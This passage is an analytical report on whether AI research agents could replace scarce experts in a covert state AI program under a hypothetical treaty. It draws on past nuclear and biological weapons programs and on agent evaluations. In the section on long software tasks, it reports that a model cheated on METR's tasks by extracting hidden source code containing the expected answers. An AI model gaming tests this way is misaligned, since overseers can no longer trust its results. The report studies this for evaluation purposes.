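# AI research assistants as substitutes for scarce experts in secret AI programs

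## Why experts are scarce in a secret AI program

AI research assistants are AI models that help people build other AI models, or do parts of that work themselves. The most capable are agents, which use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing code, running an experiment with it and analyzing the result. AI companies use agents to speed up their research. If states signed an arms control agreement limiting AI development, a state that wanted to cheat would have to do the forbidden work in secret, in a covert program. The program would need skilled machine-learning researchers and engineers, who are few and whose names are often public. If agents could do these people's work, cheating would become easier.

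No state has signed such an agreement, and nobody has observed a covert program of this kind. The evidence is therefore indirect and comes from past weapons programs, tests of AI agents, AI companies' accounts of their own research, economic models and forecasts.

### The draft agreement

Much of the debate assumes a treaty like the one that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. All four work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) as a threat to human survival. They propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would halt progress toward superintelligence while leaving today's AI services in use. They concede that the political will for it does not exist yet.

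The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the proposed ceiling. To enforce these limits, the coalition would track AI chips and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, and sixteen of those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

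Limits on training alone would not work for long, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 10^23 in two years and about 4 × 10^21 in five. At that point anyone could train it without approval or monitoring.

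Article VIII of the draft also restricts research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training over many unmonitored sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. An international body would sort this research into a controlled category, which states must monitor, and a prohibited one. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay unrestricted. A companion version of the text, *Article VIII* on the If Anyone Builds It website, goes further and restricts any improvement in the efficiency of frontier AI development, deployment or use. A wider ban would bring more experts' ordinary work under watch.

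The draft relies on the scarcity of skilled people to make the research ban enforceable, because inspectors can interview researchers and follow their careers only if there are not too many of them. According to the draft, the AI models that existed when it was written were also not obviously able to advance superintelligence research much by themselves. Both assumptions weaken as agents improve.

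### What a covert program needs

Scher's follow-up paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), names chips, algorithms and data as the main drivers of AI progress. It considers three kinds of violator: a secret state project with good security, an established AI company that breaks the rules, and academics or small groups acting on their own. Only the state project could combine secrecy with serious resources.

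A secret program would need chips to train models, to test research ideas (experiment compute) and to run models after training (inference compute). Training a large model takes the most concentrated computing. A state could conceivably hide a useful number of chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, concludes that nobody could rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Small experiments need far fewer. Scher cites an analysis by his colleague Peter Barnett, which found that developers had worked out around half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, on fewer than eight H100-equivalents. But ideas that work at small scale often fail at large scale, so a program trying to reach the frontier would also need larger tests.

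Algorithms and data are partly public. Companies and universities have published many training methods, and some companies release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A covert program could therefore skip some of the work by improving an existing model through post-training (further training that adapts a model to particular tasks) or by using distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). These shortcuts get a program roughly to the level others have already reached, but going further takes new research.

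People turn these inputs into a working model, and much of what they know is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to write down. A paper can describe a training method without explaining how to recognize that an early version is failing. Scher argues that most AI research needs both human experts and computing power until AI models become good enough at research, and then needs only computing power. The second part is a strong claim. Before models reach that point, the question is how much of the missing experts' work agents can do, and in which jobs.

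### The two sides of the talent limit

A covert program is limited by how few capable people it can recruit without being noticed. This talent limit comes from both a shortage of skilled people and the risk of exposure, and either one alone can constrain a program.

The shortage of skill in a secret AI program comes more from gaps in what its people can do than from having too few people. Two hundred good programmers do not help much if none of them can tell why a large training run has gone wrong. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's researchers use agents, describes a loop in which researchers have to design an improvement, write tests for it, build the software to try it at scale, catch faults during training and then merge the winning ideas into a main training run. A failure at any step can hold up the whole loop.

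The risk of exposure grows with each recruit. Colleagues can notice when a researcher leaves a known post and stops publishing. Inspectors can track people with relevant experience. Under the draft agreement, inspectors would interview these people and monitor their employment, and *Article IX* on the If Anyone Builds It website adds monitoring of their whereabouts. A recruit can also become an informant, either for a foreign government or out of guilt.

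Suppose each recruit to a secret AI program had an independent 1 percent chance per year of giving it away. A program with 50 recruits would then stay secret for a year about 60 percent of the time, and one with 500 recruits less than 1 percent of the time. The 1 percent is only an illustration, and real risks are not independent, since one careless manager can expose everybody. But a program with good reason to fear leaks should still want to stay small, which makes it harder to cover every skill.

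A secret program also risks detection if it recruits the people with the most useful experience, because inspectors would watch them first. An unknown graduate attracts little attention but may never have worked on a large training run.

### How many experts there are

Nobody has an exact count of the people who can do frontier AI research. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that official labor statistics do not neatly capture AI work, and that counts of people with AI skills mix those who build AI with those who merely use it. Scher and colleagues worked around this by adding up the names that AI companies attach to their models:

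- OpenAI's GPT-5: 470 contributors
- Google's Gemini 1.5: 1,135
- Meta's Llama 3: 559
- DeepSeek-V3: 199
- Alibaba's Qwen3: 177
- Moonshot AI's Kimi K2: 168

The sum is 2,708. Anthropic, xAI and some other companies do not publish comparable lists, so the paper rounds up to about 5,000 technical staff at the top companies. This is reasonable only as an order-of-magnitude estimate. Companies use different rules for their contributor lists, which can include people who made a small contribution to one part of a model and leave out people who have the skills but worked on something else that year. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the companies have had time to hire since.

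A much smaller group may be critical. The paper puts it in the hundreds, a figure it describes as commonly believed, and cites an interview with David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab. Luan said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge computing budget for building a frontier model. That is one executive's impression, and it is about who can be trusted with very large budgets. A covert program that aimed to stay a year or two behind the frontier could probably manage with less exceptional people.

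Looser definitions give far larger groups. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. The main chip companies employ around a million people, though most of them have nothing to do with AI research. Millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI; the model-sharing site Hugging Face had 8 million users in April 2025. Scher's overall estimate is that tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier development.

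An agreement would reduce the number of people doing frontier AI research. Scher guesses that a ban would cut the total effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, because most people and companies obey the law, penalties might include prison, the work would carry a stigma, and investors would leave. If effort were proportional to headcount, the 5,000 staff at top companies would fall to the equivalent of 50 to 500 people worldwide. Scher calls the estimate informal and speculative, and says it depends on how credible enforcement is.

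The estimate also applies less well to a covert state program than to other efforts. The government would not prosecute its own recruits, and it could pay them from a secret budget and tell them that the work was a patriotic duty. Fear of domestic law and loss of investment would then do little to limit recruitment. The remaining obstacles would be the recruits' own objections, the danger of exposure abroad and the difficulty of finding suitable people quietly.

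### Large and small states

All six companies on the list of contributors are American or Chinese. The three Chinese models account for 544 of the 2,708 names, about a fifth. This concentration means the talent limit would take different forms in different countries.

A large AI power has plenty of experts but has difficulty finding enough who are both willing to work in secret and unwatched. China is the better documented case. According to a Hoover Institution and Stanford study described in *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026), China now produces frontier-model researchers who never trained, worked or published abroad. A state that can train such researchers at home can replace the people it moves into secret work, and foreign governments presumably know less about researchers who have never lived outside the country.

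China also restricts the travel of its leading AI experts. In May, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that top AI professionals at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. By September, some AI and semiconductor executives' spouses and children needed approval as well, even for short trips, according to a Bloomberg report that 黃 (2026) summarized in *怕都跑去美國？*. The reported aim is to keep technology and expertise from reaching the United States. These reports give no evidence of a covert program, but they do show that a large state can identify its key people and control their movements. The same controls would make it harder for a foreign government to turn a recruit, because an offer of asylum for the whole family has little value if the family cannot leave.

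The first obstacle for a small state, or a larger one without an AI industry, is a shortage of skill. It might have capable programmers and some university researchers but nobody who has trained a frontier model. It could try to recruit experts from abroad, but that is difficult even when done openly. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that China has introduced a visa for scientists and offered lucrative grants over the past two years, with modest success: in 2025, for every 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States, only one had moved the other way. A small state hiring in secret would have less to offer, and any candidate it approached abroad might report it.

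Many countries fall in between, with good universities and AI firms but few people who have led a large training run. It matters a great deal which jobs these countries can already fill.

### The jobs in a frontier program

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gives the most detailed public breakdown of AI R&D work. O\*NET is the database that economists use to divide American jobs into tasks. Epoch AI's researchers compiled more than sixty tasks from existing literature and brainstorming, then sorted them into six phases: Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. OpenAI has since used the scheme to classify what its own agents do. A covert program needs people or AI systems to do the work in all six phases.

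| Job | What it involves | Nearest phase in Epoch AI's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Building training software | Writing the code that trains a model across many chips, and preparing the data | Build |
| Watching runs | Following a training run as it happens, catching faults and restoring it; keeping the chips working | Run |
| Serving models | Keeping trained models running fast and reliably for their users | Run |
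| Evaluation | Writing tests of what a model can do and interpreting the results | Build, Analyze |
| Designing experiments | Turning an idea into a test that gives a clear answer at an affordable cost | Design |
| Setting direction | Choosing which ideas to pursue, scale up or drop, and dividing up the chips | Decide |

A secret program that relied on AI agents would have to serve models for its own use, even with no customers. Badly written serving code would waste inference compute that the program could not easily replace.

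Designing experiments and setting direction depend most on research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and judging what the results mean. Taste matters more when chips are scarce, because each bad choice uses computing power that could have tested a better idea. It is also hard for others to assess. A manager can see whether code runs, but may not learn for months that a research direction was a mistake.

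Epoch AI presents the breakdown as a first attempt and notes that future AI systems might make progress in ways that do not resemble current human research. For instance, an agent might not need to write a memo to another agent. A covert program might also drop some tasks that a company with customers and regulators has to do.

### Replacement, lifting and stretching

Agents can substitute for experts in three ways. They can do the expert's job (replacement), enable a less skilled person to do it (lifting), or help fewer experts do more (stretching).

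Monitoring training runs is the clearest candidate for automation. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its agents succeed at 79 percent of these monitoring tasks, compared with 25 percent for writing the code that serves models. Even at 79 percent, someone must stay on duty to notice and deal with the other fifth of cases, which may well be the hard ones.

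OpenAI's *The work now within reach* describes an example of lifting, in which teams use agents to resolve infrastructure problems that once required specialist support. OpenAI also reports that several teams that held office hours for researchers with failing experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and that one team stopped holding them. The people lifted were already researchers at a leading AI company who needed help outside their specialty. Agents would have to lift people further in a country with no such researchers.

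Stretching occurs when one researcher runs four or more agents at once, which OpenAI says a growing number of its researchers do. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes tracking the number of researchers at AI companies because headcount could fall if a few people with AI assistance can do much of the work.

These forms of substitution would help different cheaters. Replacement eases both the shortage of skill and the risk of exposure, since an agent fills the post and nobody has to be recruited. Lifting would let a program hire from the millions of people with basic AI knowledge instead of the few thousand whom inspectors would watch, but it would still have to hire just as many. Stretching reduces the number of recruits but requires an expert to begin with, so a large state that had found thirty willing specialists could gain a lot from it, while a state with none would gain nothing.

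It can be hard to tell from company data whether AI is replacing experts, helping them do more, or helping ordinary engineers do work that would otherwise need an expert. Epoch AI rates automation from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works with little or no human involvement. Only the top rating amounts to replacement. At level 4 the agent completes most of a task, but a human supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. If the supervisor has to be an expert, the agent only helps that expert do more, whereas if an ordinary engineer can supervise, the agent lets that engineer do expert work. OpenAI states that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Those people are among the most experienced in the field, and a state without anyone like them could automate much of its coding and still not know what to build.

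## What past secret weapons programs show about missing experts

States have built nuclear and biological weapons in secret, and several started without anyone who had done the work before. In the nuclear cases, missing expertise slowed programs more often than it stopped them. Most biological programs achieved less than the nuclear ones. These cases also show how long such secrets last and what exposes them.

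### What the first bomb builders had to learn

The case that experts are hard to do without draws heavily on a 1995 study of tacit knowledge by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who interviewed American nuclear weapons designers. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* includes a version of the study. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* gives the two sociologists' definition of explicit knowledge, the opposite of tacit knowledge: information that people can put into words or symbols, and so pass on in a document or computer file.

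By early 1943 physicists had the basic idea of an atomic bomb and much of the physics. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of the Los Alamos laboratory, had guessed in 1942 that about six people could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 38 scientists and assistants. Less than three years later, it had a technical staff of about 3,000. Some of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on site, but practical problems that had looked simple also took far more people than expected. In 1944 the staff found that plutonium from reactors would not work in the simplest type of bomb. They switched to a harder design, implosion, which depended on fluid dynamics, a subject few of them knew well. A British specialist, Geoffrey Taylor, supplied much of the intuition they lacked.

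Designers interviewed decades later said that a physicist needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully competent. In the late 1980s the United States had about fifty good designers. Their computer programs ran to as many as a million lines, but the designers still had to judge which results to trust. One tried to write this judgment down in a classified textbook and failed. The designers had a motive for stressing judgment, since a proposed ban on nuclear tests threatened the work through which they acquired it. MacKenzie concedes this, but reports that laboratory staff who favored a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. The designers also worked on compact, sophisticated weapons, which leave less room for error than a crude bomb.

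### Copying designs and buying equipment

The Soviet Union used espionage to make up for missing experience. No Soviet scientist had worked on the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first bombs. But in 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a diagram and detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet designers set out to copy it and took four years, slightly longer than the original project. Their leader, Yuli Khariton, recalled having to repeat all the calculations and experiments. He had asked for 70 people but needed many times that number. Manufacturing caused the most trouble, and in 1948 the program brought in an experienced mechanical engineer to run it.

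Fuchs was one of several spies who together passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study of what this history might teach about AI, concludes that spying probably helped the Soviet Union build its bomb sooner, but that it could have built one within a few years anyway.

Britain had experienced people as well as documents. More than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and after the war they helped write a manual from memory. Britain still took five years, from 1947 to 1952, to test a bomb. The scientists could list the components but did not always know how to make them. Early planners expected to need fewer than 400 staff for all atomic energy research. By 1952 there were more than 5,000, including over 1,000 working on weapons.

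China received training and plant designs from the Soviet Union but little help with the bomb itself, and took about nine years to build one. Pakistan reportedly received a complete, tested bomb design from China and still needed several years to master it.

Iraq is the closest parallel to a modern state that tries to make up for missing experts with money. Its nuclear program was well funded and had a fairly large technical workforce, a thorough collection of published research and specialized equipment from Western companies. It began in the mid-1970s and had not produced a bomb by 1991. MacKenzie cites an assessment that the program's main weakness was a lack of skilled personnel. But missing skill does not explain the whole delay. In 1981 Israel bombed the reactor that may have been meant to supply Iraq's plutonium, which left Iraq with a harder route to bomb material.

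Most of these comparisons have the same problem, because the times include producing the bomb material as well as designing the weapon. Only Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, founded in 1952, did not have to make its own material. Its staff could read everything Los Alamos had written, but few of them had designed a weapon. Its first two tests, in 1953, failed badly, and it had no success until March 1955. Livermore had deliberately chosen an unfamiliar design, though, which makes the failures weaker evidence. Outside the United States, each country's first test seems to have worked, often without help from anyone who had built a bomb before. Countries could evidently re-create the tacit knowledge they lacked if they spent enough time and money.

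Dennis reaches a similar conclusion in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article for the CIA's journal. A program without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but it probably won't stop. The delay gives other governments time to notice and respond. An AI agreement that relied on the scarcity of experts would also give governments time, but they would have less of it if AI agents shortened the delay.

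### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1960s Livermore ran the Nth Country Experiment to test how far a country could get without experienced weapons designers (National Security Archive, 2025). In spring 1964 the laboratory asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a credible nuclear weapon from published sources alone. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. None of the three had worked on weapons. The design was finished in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. Almost half of that time went into reports and other documentation (Dobson, Selden and Frank, *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment*, 1969). The physicists had chosen implosion, the harder type of bomb, partly because it was a more interesting problem.

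Whether the design would have worked is disputed. Wellerstein (2012) points out in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* that government reviewers blacked out the parts of the summary report that would settle the matter. In the surviving text, Livermore's evaluators comment that confidence in the expected yield seemed unwarranted. The only evidence of success Wellerstein found was Dobson's recollection, decades later, that a Livermore official had said the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang".

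The records published in 2025 strengthen the case that the project succeeded. A State Department notice from the time describes the design as workable, and James Frank, the veteran weapons designer who edited the laboratory's reports on the project, told officials that it had succeeded. The technical evaluation is still secret, so nobody outside government can check these claims.

The experiment's rules limited it to design and left out engineering, fabrication and the production of nuclear material, which together had taken up most of the effort in the Soviet and British programs. For the imaginary country, the physicists assumed a plant that would cost about $60 million and employ several hundred people. Livermore staff also ran calculations and experiments for them on request, which is help that a real country might lack. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it.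 These three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and the laboratory had selected them for their ability to do independent research.

A few very good beginners could learn to design a weapon from the open literature if other people did the practical work. Dobson and Selden recalled that much of the difficulty was coming up with the right questions, a skill close to what AI researchers call research taste.

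### Biological weapons

Biological weapons need no rare material, and much of the equipment is sold for civilian use. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biosecurity scholar at George Mason University, argues in the book *Barriers to Bioweapons* that knowledge is the main obstacle. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she describes Vector, a Soviet laboratory that recruited leading virologists in the 1970s. They needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with trainers from an older facility. The American program started without such trainers, and its former scientists said learning the work took them about two decades. Skill with one disease agent also transferred poorly to another, so groups that switched after failing with one had to start again.

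Iraq's program was much smaller than the Soviet one. *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, Smithson's 2025 comparison of the two, estimates that about 500 people worked in it. A microbiologist who had just finished a British doctorate led the research, and by the mid-1980s the program recruited more for loyalty to the ruling party than for skill. Iraq bought equipment and cultures abroad under cover stories and, according to the CIA, had help from visiting foreign scientists. The program restarted in 1983, and by January 1991 it had filled bombs and missile warheads with agents it had made. These weapons would probably have destroyed the agents or spread them badly, and United Nations inspectors judged that Iraq was years from solving the problem.

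The book also covers Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. *Book review*, an online review of the book, counts the cult's biological program among five that achieved little. Because the cult had to hide from its own government, its results are weak evidence of what a state can do.

Experts disagree about how much the Soviet program achieved. Ouagrham-Gormley says that only the American and Soviet programs succeeded, and only to a limited extent, while Smithson describes new engineered pathogens and enough capacity to make hundreds of tons of agent. On either view, the Soviet Union recovered from a severe loss of expertise, caused by its leaders' decades of support for Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics. Starting in 1971, the state built a modern program staffed with top graduates, which eventually employed about 65,000 people. Few states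 have that many specialists or could hide an AI program of that size.

### How the secrets came out

| Program | People | How long the secret held | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 45,000 building reactors at one site alone | From the American public, until August 1945; from Soviet intelligence, not at all | Spies, then the government's own announcement |
| Soviet biological program | About 65,000 | About 18 years, from a 1971 decree to 1989, though others suspected it | A senior defector |
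| Iraqi biological program | About 500 | About 12 years, from the 1983 restart to 1995 | Inspectors |
| South African nuclear program | Relatively few | Not from American intelligence, which followed it in some detail | Intelligence work |

According to Mackenzie and Spinardi in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Soviet intelligence knew of Western work on an atomic bomb by September 1941. That was a month before President Roosevelt first approved the American program. The Soviet Union later had sources inside Los Alamos, including Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, who were both communists. Hall, a 19-year-old physicist, approached the Soviets and offered to spy. American and British investigators did not identify Fuchs until 1949, when they matched decrypted Soviet cables to his movements. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* notes that the project needed talent too badly to be choosy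 about whom it hired. A covert AI program that was short of researchers would face the same pressure to accept risky recruits.

The Soviet biological program was much better protected. Scientists worked in closed cities under constant surveillance by the KGB, the security service. The program had four levels of access, and most people knew only their own part. Outsiders still had clues. An anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk killed dozens of people in 1979, and American intelligence reports in the 1980s linked at least seven military sites to the program. But the CIA's head of arms control said these reports had little credibility because they went beyond the evidence. Doubt ended only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain. By then the Soviet Union had spent 14 years violating the treaty that banned biological weapons.

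In 1991, Iraq made its scientists sign a document that threatened them with execution if they talked. Some inspectors suspected from their first visit that Iraq was lying, but it took them four years to force an admission. In August 1995, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamal, who had run the program, defected to Jordan.

The number of people involved does not predict how long these secrets lasted. The Soviet program had over a hundred times as many people as Iraq's and stayed hidden longer, probably because a police state at peace could control its scientists and keep inspectors out. The sample is also biased, since a program that nobody exposed would not appear in it. Agents could reduce the number of potential defectors in an AI program, but Pasechnik and Kamal both managed other people, and a program is likely to need human leaders even after automating most of its technical jobs.

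### How far the comparison holds for AI

Copying an AI model is much easier than copying a nuclear weapon. A Soviet engineer with drawings of the bomb still had to build one, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model has a working copy, and its parameters hold much of what its developers learned. The download does not include the failed experiments or the developers' reasons for their choices, which a program would need to improve on the model.

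Learning by trial and error should also be faster in AI than it was in nuclear weapons programs. Nuclear tests were few and expensive, and they destroyed the instruments closest to the explosion. AI researchers can run small experiments repeatedly and record everything that happens. A very large training run is more like a nuclear test, since a program can afford only a few.

Developing AI also involves practical work. When thousands of chips train one model together, some will fail, and a fault in the network or cooling can hold up all of them. Technicians learn to diagnose such faults by running large clusters. A secret program could not easily call in the chip maker's engineers, and if it had never run a large cluster, it could lose months learning how.

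Research taste may be the hardest kind of expertise to obtain. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that spies could pass on engineering details but not easily taste. It cites AI researcher Rohin Shah's observation that advanced doctoral students at Berkeley have much better taste than beginners, and professors better taste still. It also argues that spying would matter most if progress depended on a few abstract ideas, and less if it came mainly from using more computing power.

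Tacit knowledge can also become part of a machine. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. Each laboratory at first depended on one technician who was skilled at it, but laboratories could later buy a machine that did the job. AI agents might do the same for research skills. But Iraq bought advanced equipment and still lacked people who could use it well. George Mason University (2024) summarizes Ouagrham-Gormley's view that new technologies, including AI, create problems that take new expertise to solve. Users can ask an agent what went wrong, which Iraq could not do with its equipment, but a user without experience may not recognize a bad answer.

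How much expertise a program needs depends on its goal. The well-documented nuclear programs after 1945 all treated their first bomb as a step toward a more advanced arsenal, and MacKenzie cannot rule out that a crude weapon would take much less skill. A covert AI program that only adapted existing models would likewise need fewer experts.

### Weighing proliferation against detection

AI can help inspectors as well as cheaters. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, propose comparing the two effects by dividing technologies into those that make it easier to build nuclear weapons in secret and those that make it easier to detect such work. The first group includes 3D printing, simulation software and AI models that could substitute for skilled personnel. The second includes better satellites and software that searches trade records for suspicious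 purchases.

Their Relative Advantage Index is a subtraction:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

P(t) is a cheater's ability to evade detection at time t, and D(t) is the ability of other countries to detect it. A positive index means cheaters are more likely to succeed unnoticed. Allison and Herzog start P at 20 and D at 50, so the index begins at −30, which favors detection. They assume that P follows an S-curve, growing rapidly and then leveling off, because companies keep improving general-purpose AI for commercial reasons. D rises in steps, usually after a crisis. For example, governments strengthened nuclear inspections after they discovered Iraq's program in 1991.

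How soon P overtakes D depends heavily on how fast P grows. If P follows an S-curve toward a ceiling of 100 with a growth rate of 0.5 per year, it would overtake a constant D of 50 after about 2.8 years. At half that growth rate, it would take about 5.5 years. If P grew at the original rate but D jumped to 65 before the curves crossed, detection would stay ahead for about four years. The ceiling, growth rates and jump are invented for illustration.

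Allison and Herzog chose their starting values to reflect a consensus that detection is now ahead, and they present the index as an aid to thinking, not as a forecast. Its main weakness for judging the talent limit is that it combines the ability to build a weapon with the ability to hide the work. An agent that writes better training code helps a program build a model, but it helps hide the program only if it also lets the program employ fewer people or use less equipment.

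Other scholars doubt that states will absorb the new technologies so easily, because complexity, tacit knowledge and weak institutions slowed earlier nuclear programs. Allison and Herzog reply that commercial AI is so common that states probably already have people who can use it, much as Ukraine's drone racers became the core of its military drone operations.

Unlike nuclear treaties, which leave commercial AI free to improve, an agreement limiting AI development would change the growth of P by slowing the improvement of the agents a cheater could use. Agents already released would remain available, so much would depend on how good they were when the agreement took effect.

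## Controlled tests of agents and of people using them

Agents can already do most of the engineering in a small AI research project, and on some tasks the best of them choose experiments more efficiently than human experts. They do much worse at inventing new methods and at judging what a result means. These findings come from agents working alone, so they are evidence about whether agents can replace experts. Most of the evidence on what less skilled people can do with an agent's help comes from work other than AI research.

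### Long software tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can finish. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR paid skilled professionals to attempt most of them and timed the successful attempts. It runs each agent on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human completion time. The agent's 50 percent time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts a 50 percent chance of success.

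The professionals have about five years of experience on average, but they start each task without any background. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. An agent with an eight-hour horizon therefore may not be able to do what an engineer who knows the project well does in a day. Agents also do worse on messy tasks, where it is less clear what counts as success.

Reliability falls steeply as tasks get longer. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR reported in May 2026 that the best public models had a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 61 hours, and an 80 percent horizon of only about 1.5 hours. A simple curve passes through both points:

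p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/12)^(2/3))

Here t is the human time in hours and p is the agent's chance of success. On this curve, the agent has a 90 percent chance of success only on tasks that take a human about 27 minutes or less. The 27-minute figure is an illustration, and METR says it would need many more tasks to measure very high reliability. But a program that gave such an agent day-long tasks would have to expect it to fail about half the time.

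Cheating makes the newest figures hard to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Sol's 50 percent horizon is about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, over 270 hours if it counts as success, and 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours) if METR discards the attempts that involved cheating. METR considers none of these figures robust, and its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It does not appear to have published a horizon for any later model.

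A program without experts would be more vulnerable to this problem. METR's reviewers know the tasks and look for cheating, but a novice manager might accept a faked result as finished work.

### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests one part of research taste, the ability to design experiments and learn from their results. It separates this skill from coding by dividing the work between two agents. The model under test, the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A second agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the results. The Researcher then proposes another experiment, and the two repeat this process until they have used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed. The Coder is always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, so a better final score should reflect better choices by the Researcher.

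The eight tasks include selecting training data, training language models and post-training existing ones. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, who had recently worked at organizations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same Coder and budgets as the models but no AI help in designing experiments. The best human attempt on each task became the baseline.

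The main result is a ratio:

compute multiplier = chip time the expert needed / chip time the model needed

The multiplier is the expert's time divided by the model's time to reach the same score, which is the final score of whichever run did worse. If an expert took 40 hours and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, so it would typically need about 17 hours to match the best expert's 40-hour score. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs, including their pay.

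Beating the best of two or more specialists is a demanding standard. The result is still imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude between them. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, although their final scores, regardless of how much computing they used, have doubled only about every 15 months.

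A covert program would not need a separate agent to write the code. When Jaffe and Sherburn let Opus 4.8 design and run its own experiments, it did about as well as when it worked through the Coder. Extra thinking may also reduce the number of experiments needed. When they made an older model, Opus 5.0, think for longer between experiments, its efficiency rose by an estimated 38 percent and its cost by 53 percent, though the efficiency gain could be due to chance.

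These results suggest that agents could replace some of the people whom inspectors would watch most closely, if somebody has already defined the problem. TasteVal gives each Researcher a chosen problem, prepared data and a score that usually takes less than ten minutes to compute. People spent about 30 hours designing and building each task. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant, and the comparison put the model at a disadvantage because the experts had been able to see their scores. But much frontier research has no such score, so a program would have to devise its own.

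TasteVal also uses one chip at a time. An agent that gets a result in half the time on one chip would not necessarily get it with half as many chips in a large cluster, where many experiments run at once.

In two older tests, RE-Bench (2024) and PaperBench (2025), agents did better than people when both had small budgets and worse when both had large ones. METR's *Expenditure Horizon* (2026) reports the same pattern in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that human contributors needed about $2,500 worth of labor for each 1 percent improvement. The best agents it tried, running GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, were more cost-effective than people only up to about $3,000, or a little over 1 percent of improvement. Two older models made no real progress, and their apparent gains vanished when METR repeated the measurements.

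The contest may be harder for agents than TasteVal because people had already spent more than a year finding the easy improvements. A covert program adapting an existing model to a new purpose would probably find more easy improvements than one trying to improve on the world's best training methods.

### Inventing a method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether agents can introduce a method that works better than existing ones, as a good machine-learning paper does. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes its first results. Epoch gave two models 3,000 hours of chip time each to develop a new post-training method that would beat Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a strong method that human researchers had recently published. In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper in training, and the agents had no internet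 access.

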